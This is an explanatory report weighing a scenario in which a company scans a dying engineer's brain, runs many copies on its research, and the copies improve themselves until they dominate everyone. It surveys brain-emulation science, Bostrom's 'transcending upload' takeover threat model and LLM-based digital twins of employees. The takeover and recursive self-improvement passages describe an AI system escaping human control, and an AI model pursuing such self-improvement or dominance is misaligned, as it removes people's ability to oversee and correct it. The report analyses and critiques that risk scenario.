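# Whole-brain emulation of an employee as a route to AI that takes over research and development

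## What does the scenario say, and where does it come from?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings, at whatever level of detail turns out to matter. The model would then behave like the person for the same reasons the person does. Writers call such a model an emulation or, in older work, an upload. Nobody has made one of a human being, and neuroscientists are a long way from being able to.

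Since the 1990s, a few economists and philosophers have asked what would follow if somebody succeeded in emulating a whole human brain. In one possible scenario, a company makes a working emulation of an employee, runs many copies of it at once and assigns them its research. The copies use that research to improve themselves, and the result is a very powerful AI system that dominates everyone else.

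In this report, the original is the biological person whose brain the company scanned. A copy is one running instance of the emulation. Two copies started from the same file begin identical and diverge as their experiences differ. A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation, from which the company can start new copies at any time. De novo AI is AI that engineers build and train without copying any particular brain, and it includes every AI system now in use.

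### Six claims and one employee

The scenario is a sequence of six claims. As an example, the employee could be Ruth Halloran, an invented engineer. She is 58, terminally ill, and better than anyone else at her company at writing software that spreads very large computations over thousands of processors.

1. Engineers can scan a human brain in enough detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the mapping of single synapses (the junctions between neurons) as destructive work on dead tissue. So Halloran signs a contract, and after her death the company preserves her brain, slices it and images the slices.
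2. Engineers can run the scan. Software traces the neurons and their connections through the images, gives each a mathematical description of how it responds and changes, and sets the whole model going. A copy of Halloran wakes at a simulated desk and recognises her old manager on a video call.
3. The copy can do the original's job. With a virtual screen and keyboard, she picks up the project that Halloran left half finished.
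4. Copies can do the company's research. Once the first copy has settled in, the company stores a saved state and starts a thousand more copies from it. Some write code and some check it, while others spend months learning chip design. Between them they cover what the research department used to do.
5. The copies can improve themselves. They start with the software that runs them, making it cheaper and then faster. Later they alter the emulated brain itself, and the altered copies are better than their predecessors at finding the next alteration. This is recursive self-improvement: a system making itself better at making itself better.
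6. The result outruns all rivals. The improvements come so quickly that no other company, no government and no de novo AI catches up.

Each claim presupposes the ones above it, so the probability of the full scenario is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down to the sixth. For illustration, someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would have to give the full scenario about 26 per cent. This is a reason to assess the claims one at a time and not judge the scenario by how smoothly it reads.

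Even if the later steps of the scenario fail, the earlier ones would still change the world. If copies can do Halloran's job but cannot make themselves smarter, companies could still duplicate skilled workers at will, which alone would upset most labour markets. The claim about rivals also depends on what others have built, because Halloran's copies could improve very quickly and still lose to a de novo AI that was already improving faster.

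### Emulation is more than imitation

Much depends on what it means to "run" Halloran. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation, in their sense, matches the outputs of the system it models, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but can use any internal means to do so. An emulation matches the outputs because it carries out the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

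Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would access the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the internal state of the brain that produced it, so many different brains could have written the same text. The model may therefore do well on questions close to its training text, but it is likely to fail on unfamiliar ones, where the answer depends on brain mechanisms that it never captured.

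The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also gives a strict version in a footnote. Suppose a system has an internal state $x$. At each step the state changes by a rule $f$, which takes in the current inputs $I$, and the system gives off an output $O$ by a second rule $g$:

$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ and $O(t) = g(x(t))$

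A second system has its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same series of inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A diary model's $F$ resembles nothing in the writer's head, and the model succeeds because its outputs happen to look right.

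Taken literally, the strict definition is too demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a minute difference at the start grows until the two systems behave differently. Real brains are noisy and still think coherently, so they suggest it may be enough for the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something that the original might well have done. By that standard, two copies of Halloran who start the same morning from the same saved state could write different programs without either being a faulty copy.

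Zanichelli and colleagues set out the minimum properties a model needs to count as an emulation, and call it "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. A model can meet these criteria and still have low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't closely match the original's behaviour, memory, character and learning. Fidelity is a matter of degree, and researchers would have to measure it separately. How much fidelity an employer needs depends on what the emulation is for. A copy that has lost Halloran's childhood memories may be good enough for writing code, but much less suitable for an employer who wants her judgement.

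### Where the pieces come from

The economist Robin Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is the classic statement of the idea that an emulation would be a profitable worker. Hanson supposes that building AI from scratch is very hard, so that computers reach the raw power of a brain long before anyone knows how to program intelligence into them. Emulation then offers a shortcut, which he compares to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does, provided she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers would need a good model of small brain units, such as synapses or cells, and a way to read the state and connections of every unit in one brain, but they would not need to understand how the whole brain thinks.

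Hanson's main contribution was the economics. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for company and is offered money to pay for a copy of herself. She might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover its upkeep. If wages are high enough, nobody has to donate the hardware, because the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Hanson argues that a handful of lawyers who think this way would be enough to push the wage for contract law down towards the lowest that any one of them will accept, and that a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of that one person.

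That is why a company might fill a department with copies of Ruth Halloran. But Hanson's argument covers only the job market. In it, copies compete with one another and drive down their own pay, and no single copy takes control of anything. He also concedes that a large group of copies may lack variety of thought, which would handicap them in fields where creativity matters, presumably including research.

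The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the takeover in *Existential Risks* (2002), which catalogues ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. One entry is titled "Take-over by a transcending upload". Like Hanson, Bostrom supposes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. An uploaded mind would be much easier to enhance than a biological one, since its owner could run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its architecture. Past a certain point, the enhanced upload might work out how to make itself smarter, and each smarter version would be better at designing the next. If this process accelerated suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else stayed at roughly the human level. It could then invent new technologies very quickly and, if it wished, stop anyone else from uploading.

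Bostrom files this outcome under "shrieks", his word for futures in which some form of advanced civilisation does arise but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Humanity need not go extinct. The trouble is that the future would reflect the preferences of a single mind, possibly a selfish one. (The mind could also be plural: Carl Shulman later described "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.)

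The passage is short, and nearly every step in it is conditional. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that enhancement leads to a feedback loop, then considers what happens if the loop is sudden. He does not argue that it would be sudden, or explain why early gains would lead to larger ones rather than smaller ones. He says the shriek scenarios appear to have substantial probability, but he is judging the whole group, which also includes badly programmed superintelligence and a repressive world government. His paper is best read as the origin of the two most dramatic claims in the chain, self-improvement and the defeat of all rivals, and evidence for them would have to come from elsewhere.

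Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report treats the first step, creating the emulation, as an engineering problem. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and it divides the task into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating the very large model that results. The most important of the assumptions it lists is "scale separation", which means that below some level of detail the brain's finer workings stop mattering individually, much as a programmer can ignore the electric currents inside a chip and think only about bits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level above that of single atoms.

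The report also ranks levels of success in a way that fits Halloran's case well. At one level, an emulation behaves like a generic human being, with the full human capacity to learn. At the next, an individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular person. Above that is a "social role-fit emulation", which can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. An employer needs this last kind, which the report names but does not examine. The workshop deliberately excluded social and economic consequences, identity and ethics, so the roadmap does not support any part of the scenario beyond building the model.

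In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers how detailed computer simulations of specific people would affect the pace of economic growth and invention. The simplest way to make such a simulation would be to emulate the person's brain. Digital people could run much faster than biological ones. They could make temporary copies that finish a task and then retire, running slowly at low cost. A digital person could also split into hundreds of copies, let each try a different approach to a problem, then keep and copy the most successful one. This last method matters to the scenario because it would let copies get better at their work without anyone understanding how a brain produces intelligence.

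In a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky says that an ordinary company could hire a digital person. A simple virtual office with a browser and a keyboard would be enough for most remote work. He also suggests that early digital people might work for the company that copied them, trying to make later ones cheaper to run. Halloran's copies do nearly the same thing.

Karnofsky's other idea does not involve emulating a brain. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, which is an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially everything humans now do to advance science and technology. Engineers would produce it by machine learning, training some systems to write papers or design experiments and others to judge the results. More ideas would lead to more and better systems,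 which would then have more ideas. He adds that such systems might be less attached to an existing identity and personality than digital copies of humans, and so quicker to edit their own minds. He leaves open whether this would lead to runaway self-improvement. Even without it, he argues, systems only as good as humans at making more of themselves could cause an explosion in science, for the same reasons that digital people could.

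If machine learning can automate research, the last steps of the scenario, from research through self-improvement to dominance, can happen without a scanned employee, and emulation is only one of several ways to reach them. Karnofsky expects the reverse of Hanson's order, with advanced AI coming before digital people. In the FAQ, he says that neuroscience is nowhere near ready for uploading, and that digital people might arrive within decades mainly because advanced AI would speed up the science needed to create them.

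Fiction writers have given the employer a larger role than the theorists did. In the animated series *Pantheon*, which began in 2022 and draws on short stories by Ken Liu, a technology firm uploads an engineer and keeps him at work. The short story "Lena", by the pseudonymous writer qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article from the future. Its opening, reproduced in the blog post *As a friend described it*, is about a 2031 snapshot of a neurology graduate's brain, the first that a computer could run without the model quickly crashing. *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) recounts how the snapshot starts an industry of "workloading", in which virtual machines run virtual humans. The snapshot never takes over the world, and Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, traces how it goes from popular to overused to obsolete, as most old software does. These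 stories make it easy to picture a firm owning a person's saved state, but they are not evidence that anyone could make one. Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for the tendency of people who meet the future mostly through films and novels to overrate scenarios that make a good plot.

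## How close is anyone to emulating a particular person?

Nobody is close to emulating a particular person. No laboratory has emulated the whole nervous system of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Since Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, researchers have become much better at mapping the wiring of small brains. They have made less progress in measuring the activity of all the neurons in a brain, and very little in working out how those neurons change as an animal learns.

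Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. To copy Ruth Halloran, the company would have to record her brain's activity while she was alive, map its structure after she died, and build a model that matched both the recordings and the map.

### Recording activity

Neurons signal mostly by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to other cells. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how strongly it drives the neurons it connects to. Modellers need recordings of living neurons to fill in those numbers and, later, to check the finished model.

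Calcium imaging records the most neurons at once. Researchers genetically alter an animal so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires, and then film the glow through a microscope. One group filmed up to a million neurons across a mouse's cortex, but at only two frames per second, which is too slow to catch single spikes. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the electrical change. It is fast enough to catch single spikes, but the signal is faint, and one of the widest recordings so far covers between a quarter and a third of a larval zebrafish's brain. Electrodes pick up every spike, but only from neurons very close to them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and at the same time.

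Recording neural activity is even harder in people. Researchers can't ethically engineer a person's neurons to glow, and light scatters so much in brain tissue that even in mice the best microscopes see only the outermost millimetre or so. Recording individual neurons in people therefore requires electrodes, usually during brain surgery. In one study of eight patients, silicon probes picked up at most about 100 neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Functional MRI covers the whole brain from outside the skull, but even a fine-grained scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point and lags seconds behind their activity. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron will never be feasible. So the company might record a few hundred of Halloran's neurons, and would have to infer the activity of the rest from her dead tissue.

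### Mapping structure

A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, so a usable map needs a data point every 10 to 20 nanometres in all three dimensions. For most of the history of connectome mapping, only electron microscopes could achieve that resolution.

Technicians first wash chemicals through the brain to fix its structure, then remove it, stain it with heavy metals and set it in resin. An electron beam can image only a very thin section or an exposed surface, so they either cut the block into slices tens of nanometres thick, or photograph its face, shave off a layer and photograph the next one. Both methods destroy the brain and leave only a stack of images. X-ray and light microscopes can handle thicker pieces but also need fixed tissue, which is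 why Halloran's contract takes effect only at her death. The company gets one attempt, because it can't replace any slices that a technician ruins.

Software then follows each fibre from image to image. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single mistake may fuse two neurons into one or cut off a branch halfway. People have to find and correct these errors, and this proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total cost in estimates for mouse brains. Better software has greatly reduced the time needed. In 2018, tracing a neuron in the fruit fly brain took about 11 hours of human work. FlyWire, a later project that mapped the whole brain of an adult female fly, needed about 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron.

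Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Even at $100 each, mapping Halloran's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, which is still far too expensive.

Expansion microscopy might bring the price down further. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells when it absorbs water, expanding the tissue evenly in all directions. An ordinary light microscope can't separate two features less than about 250 nanometres apart, but if the tissue has grown to 16 times its original width, that distance corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain. Light microscopes cost less than electron microscopes, and coloured labels can pick out particular proteins that help determine a synapse's strength. Electron microscope images contain very little of this chemical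 information.

Two estimates for the mouse show how uncertain it is that costs will fall much further. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, studied what it would take to map a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, gives Wellcome's figures: $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. Schons now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million. He points to three recent advances. One is a gel that expands tissue to 20 times its normal size. Another, from the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio, gives each neuron a "barcode" of proteins so that software can recognise the same cell on the far side of a gap. The third is PATHFINDER, a program released by Google Research that can proofread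 about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

The $100 million is a projection, and nobody has tested these methods at anything near the necessary scale. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about 10 million cubic microns of mouse brain, and a whole mouse brain is roughly 45,000 times larger. The 2025 report itself calls barcoding unproven at scale. At the rate Schons gives for PATHFINDER, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take nearly 7 million hours, or five years with about 150 processes running in parallel, which sounds achievable.

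Barcoding would also require Halloran to have gene therapy throughout her brain before she died, because the barcodes are proteins that living neurons make after an engineered virus delivers the genes. Even if the company could map her brain at Schons's mouse prices, it would cost about $120 billion when scaled by number of neurons, or $300 billion when scaled by volume.

### Models of worms, fish and flies

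The table gives the state of mapping and recording in five species, as Zanichelli and colleagues found it in September 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Largest map at the level of synapses | Most single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several times over | about 150 |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | about 80,000, once a second |
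| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain, female and male | part of the brain only |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | up to 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about 100 |

To simulate a brain from a map, a modeller must add rules for how each neuron behaves. In the simplest common scheme, a model neuron adds up the signals it receives, steadily loses charge, fires when its charge reaches a threshold, and then resets. More detailed schemes divide each neuron into compartments and track the separate channels that let charged particles through its membrane.

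John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after some 15 years of work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), represents 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles, and the body's surroundings feed back into the neurons. The virtual worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag but does little else. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food, and learns which smells to avoid.

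Researchers have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm's 300 neurons for 40 years and still haven't been able to emulate them. One reason is that the diagram leaves out much of the signalling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on individual neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can alter a neuron's behaviour for seconds or hours. None of the worm simulations includes neuropeptides.

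Most fish models cover a single circuit or reflex. The simZFish robot, for example, holds its position in moving water by sight, as a larval zebrafish does. Its controller treats whole groups of similar neurons as single units. A few models cover most of the brain. For one described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers filmed about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then trained a model to predict how the activity would continue. The model uses no wiring diagram, and because it has no body, it predicts brain activity but produces no behaviour.

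The fruit fly has given the best evidence that a wiring diagram can go a long way. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley published a model of about 127,400 fly neurons and more than 50 million synapses, using the leaky-bucket scheme. The strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ was

$w_{ij} = s_i \, n_{ij} \, W$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them on the map, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if neuron $i$ excites other cells and $-1$ if it inhibits them. $W$ is a single number for the entire brain, and the only one the team adjusted. They set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second produced about 80 per cent of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then asked the model which other neurons would take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and compared its answers with experiments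 on flies. It was right in 91 per cent of 164 cases.

That is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number, but it covers only two simple behaviours. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no body, leaves out the direct electrical junctions between neurons, and treats dopamine as another excitatory signal.

### The fly in a virtual body

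In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to a post by its chief executive, Michael Andregg, reproduced on the site TechYes, Eon applied Shiu's neuron model to the FlyWire connectome and used the result to control a simulated body. The emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons, and the body ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the video, a fly walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell, extends its proboscis and eats. It moves a little clumsily and with pauses, much as a real insect does, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

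Neuroscientists quickly objected, and *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the blog Preserving Hope, sets out their complaints. Eon had at first released videos but no data. A real fly keeps track of its heading with a ring of neurons, around which a patch of activity moves as the fly turns, and Eon hadn't shown this in its model. The model also seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain was moving the legs. A few days later Eon published a technical account describing how it had joined existing models of the brain and the body. This sharpened the objections, and some scientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

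Andregg conceded part of this, telling Mindplex for its article *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Somebody therefore had to decide which signals from the brain should produce which movements. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said publicly that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

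Two weeks after the announcement, a preprint gave a further reason to distrust the video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers had used a neural network based on the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to drive a virtual fly's body. If deep learning can fit a worm's wiring to a fly's body, lifelike walking is very weak evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body. The feeding response is more credible, because Shiu's group had already predicted it from the wiring and tested the prediction on live flies. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed criteria of success, which the field still lacks.

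### Mice and people

Nobody has a complete connectome for any mammal, so the largest mammalian models rely on averages and guesswork. In late 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told SciTechDaily (*Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*) that the project gave the team confidence that much larger models were achievable, though he was talking about the computing. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't reproduce any particular mouse's cortex.

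The best map of human brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. That is 0.00007 per cent of a brain. The map contains about 16,000 cells and takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people had proofread only 104 of the cells when the team first released it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scanning the rest of a brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

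Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons. According to Asimov Press, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran on 14,000 graphics processors and simulated roughly five minutes of brain activity at about a hundredth of real speed. After the team fitted it to functional MRI data, its activity correlated with the real signals at 0.75 across the cortex.

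In a sense, a model of a particular person already exists, with that person's anatomy at the scale of millimetres. It can't include their memories, because those depend on connections that no MRI scan can detect.

### Why a particular employee is harder

A researcher who only wanted a working human brain could fill many gaps in the scan with typical values. If a patch of cortex was missing, statistics from other people's brains might be good enough, and the result might learn to talk and reason like anybody else. Halloran's employer wants what is particular to her, namely what she remembers about the company's software and her sense of which bug to look at first. These presumably lie in the differences between her connections and the average person's, so filling a gap with averages would leave the brain working but remove some of that knowledge and judgment.

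Such differences exist even in very simple animals. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections varied between worms of the same age and sex. A modeller who wants a generic worm can average out this variation, but a company that wants to emulate Halloran would need to reproduce the variation that distinguishes Halloran from other people.

A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick makes a similar point about "digital twins", models of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises the review's argument that fidelity depends on how completely scientists can measure the brain, and that a computer big enough to simulate every neuron doesn't help if nobody knows what to put into it. Zhang and colleagues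 expect human twins to be hybrids, with detailed microscopy in a few small regions, statistical estimates over larger areas, and MRI for the overall layout. A hybrid might be useful in medicine, but it would be a poor emulation of Halloran, since most of its synapses would be estimated from statistics about other people.

The newest projects are at an early stage. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and noted doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, describing a digital twin as a recreation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt. The ability to learn and adapt is one of the weakest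 points of today's models.

### Learning and character

Even a flawless map of Halloran's brain would show it at only one moment. A working brain's neurons and synapses keep changing with experience, and this report calls the biological rules that govern those changes "update rules". Some changes take minutes, while others, such as the growth of new branches, take days or weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely cannot track these structural changes reliably. Schons, in the Asimov Press essay, says that any real emulation must include such changes, along with wiring, hormones and some cells other than neurons, and that no existing model has all of them.

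Most models hold the synapses fixed. A copy of Halloran built this way might recognise her old manager and follow a conversation for a minute, because activity circulating among neurons can keep a thought going for a while. She would form no lasting memory of the conversation. People with severe damage to the hippocampus, a region the brain needs for storing new memories, can have much the same problem. They may be intelligent and good company, but they would struggle to learn chip design.

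Slightly wrong rules for updating synapses could be worse than none. If synapses strengthened too easily, the copy might start well and then overwrite old skills with new ones, or drift into something like a seizure, and the company might not notice for weeks.

The rules by which a brain's structure determines its function are probably much the same from one person to the next, and many may be shared with other mammals. Researchers could therefore learn them once, from animals and from tissue that surgeons remove, and use them in every later emulation. Only the memories would have to come from Halloran's own brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar strategy of measuring everything in a few small animals, learning the rules, and applying them to brains too large to record. Nobody knows yet how well this strategy would carry over from flies to people.

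Character may depend on brain chemistry that the scan barely captures. Three glasses of wine can make a careful engineer careless without rewiring her brain, and a change in thyroid hormone can alter someone's mood for months. In animals, neuropeptides help regulate aggression, feeding and sleep. Mass spectrometry has found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, but researchers have sensors for only a handful of them. A copy with perfect wiring and slightly wrong chemistry might know everything Halloran knew but be more impulsive, or less interested in the work. It could still write code, but it is unclear whether anyone should trust its judgement. The 2025 report, the most thorough survey of the field, explicitly excludes personality preservation from its scope.

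### Would perfect wiring be enough?

Suppose the company had a perfect model of every neuron and synapse in Halloran's head. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), argues that optimism about emulation would still be misplaced, and that emulation is at best no more compelling than other speculative routes to superintelligence. Someone can accept that thinking is a form of computation and still doubt that a wiring model performs the right computation. Perhaps part of what Halloran knows is stored in molecules inside her cells, or depends on chemicals that spread between them. A model that left those out could include all of her connections but lack some of her abilities.

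The worm experiment provides evidence for this worry, since signals in the worm often didn't follow the wiring. Matching the brain's activity wouldn't settle the question either. Different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out in discussing an earlier simulation of rat cortex. A model may therefore fit all the available recordings and still fail on unfamiliar problems, as the diary model would.

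Defenders of emulation can answer that they never proposed to copy wiring alone. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for whatever level of detail turns out to matter, so if molecules inside cells matter, the emulation has to include them. This defends emulation in principle but makes it harder in practice, because researchers would have to measure each extra layer of detail in a dead brain, and electron microscopes don't record most of it.

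David Chalmers, another philosopher, has written about uploading by gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced Halloran's neurons one at a time with devices that responded to every input exactly as the originals did, her remaining neurons would receive the same signals as before, so her behaviour wouldn't change at any step, including the last. Chalmers is mainly interested in whether her consciousness would survive, and Mandelbaum's paper ends with considerations in favour of a biological theory of consciousness, on which it might not. An employer only needs her behaviour to be preserved, so if the devices do match her neurons, the copy can do the job whether or not it is conscious.

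Chalmers's argument, however, assumes that the replacement device responds just as the neuron did, which is what Mandelbaum's opponents need to establish. A device that copies a neuron's synapses but ignores the peptides around it does not respond to every input as the original did. Researchers can test how much this matters, and the worm is the best animal to test it in. In 2023 one group proposed to stimulate the worm's neurons systematically over thousands of hours of experiments, measure how every neuron responds to its inputs, and then simulate the animal's full range of behaviour. If a model with the right wiring and the right responses still couldn't learn to avoid a bad smell, Mandelbaum's doubts would look well founded. If it could, researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time to see which ones were necessary.

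## Could a model trained on an employee's records do instead?

Halloran's employer could get something that acts a little like her without waiting for neuroscience. It already has her email, her code, her comments on other people's code and the documents she wrote over many years. It could give these to a large language model and ask it to act as her. This is behavioural imitation, and the model trained on a diary was a simple case of it. People who build such models often call them digital twins, but unlike the neuroscientists' twins, they involve no brain measurements.

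### How to make one

The simplest method is prompting. An engineer puts the records into the model's context, the text it processes before replying, and instructs it to answer as Halloran would. Prompting doesn't change the model, so it can imitate Halloran in one conversation and her manager in another.

A career's worth of records may be too long to include in full, so somebody has to condense it. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does this automatically. A user gives it a colleague's chats, emails, design documents and code reviews, and a language model turns them into two main files, one on how the person works, including procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and one on how they communicate. An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out tasks by itself, then loads the files as instructions. For an engineer like Halloran,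 the work file might include an instruction to check a colleague's code for exposed data before less important problems. If a former teammate objects that she would never say something, the tool records the correction and keeps the old version in case the change was a mistake.

Further training, or fine-tuning, does change the model. Engineers show it many examples and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs more closely resemble them. For Halloran, the examples might be bug reports paired with the fixes she wrote. Training on them could in principle capture habits that nobody, including Halloran, had thought to write down.

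### How well do twins predict their originals?

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, because researchers can easily compare a twin's answers with the original person's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The same people answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. The team then put each person's transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to respond as that person. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, so the team could measure how often their answers stayed the same.

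The data were cheap to collect. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, whereas mapping Halloran's brain would cost trillions of dollars.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) says the original version of the interview study reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, an American survey of social attitudes. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by people's own consistency on a retest. The figure is easy to misread, because a guess that ignores the person also scores well. Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and the new results include several such guesses.

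| How the answer was chosen | Match with the person's actual answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

On these figures, always picking the most common answer gives a relative accuracy of 75 per cent. Knowing someone's age, race, politics and so on adds only about a point to the raw score. The interview and surveys together add a further 12 points, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic guess and the person's own consistency. Most of that gain came from facts rather than the person's way of speaking. When the team replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. The model could sometimes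 find the answer in the transcript or infer it from what the person had said. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The twins did much worse at the economic games, in which players make decisions such as how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's own choices shifted by 0.21 over the two weeks, and guessing the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Twins with demographic details were off by 0.27. Twins with the surveys and the two-hour life-story interview were off by 0.29, so the interview did not help the model predict people's choices in these games.

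Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller, openly available model, which reached 75.2 per cent on the survey when given the interviews and surveys. Its training examples came from other participants who had answered the same questions, so it could learn which life stories tend to go with which answers. Halloran's employer could use this method only if it had similar records for many other engineers.

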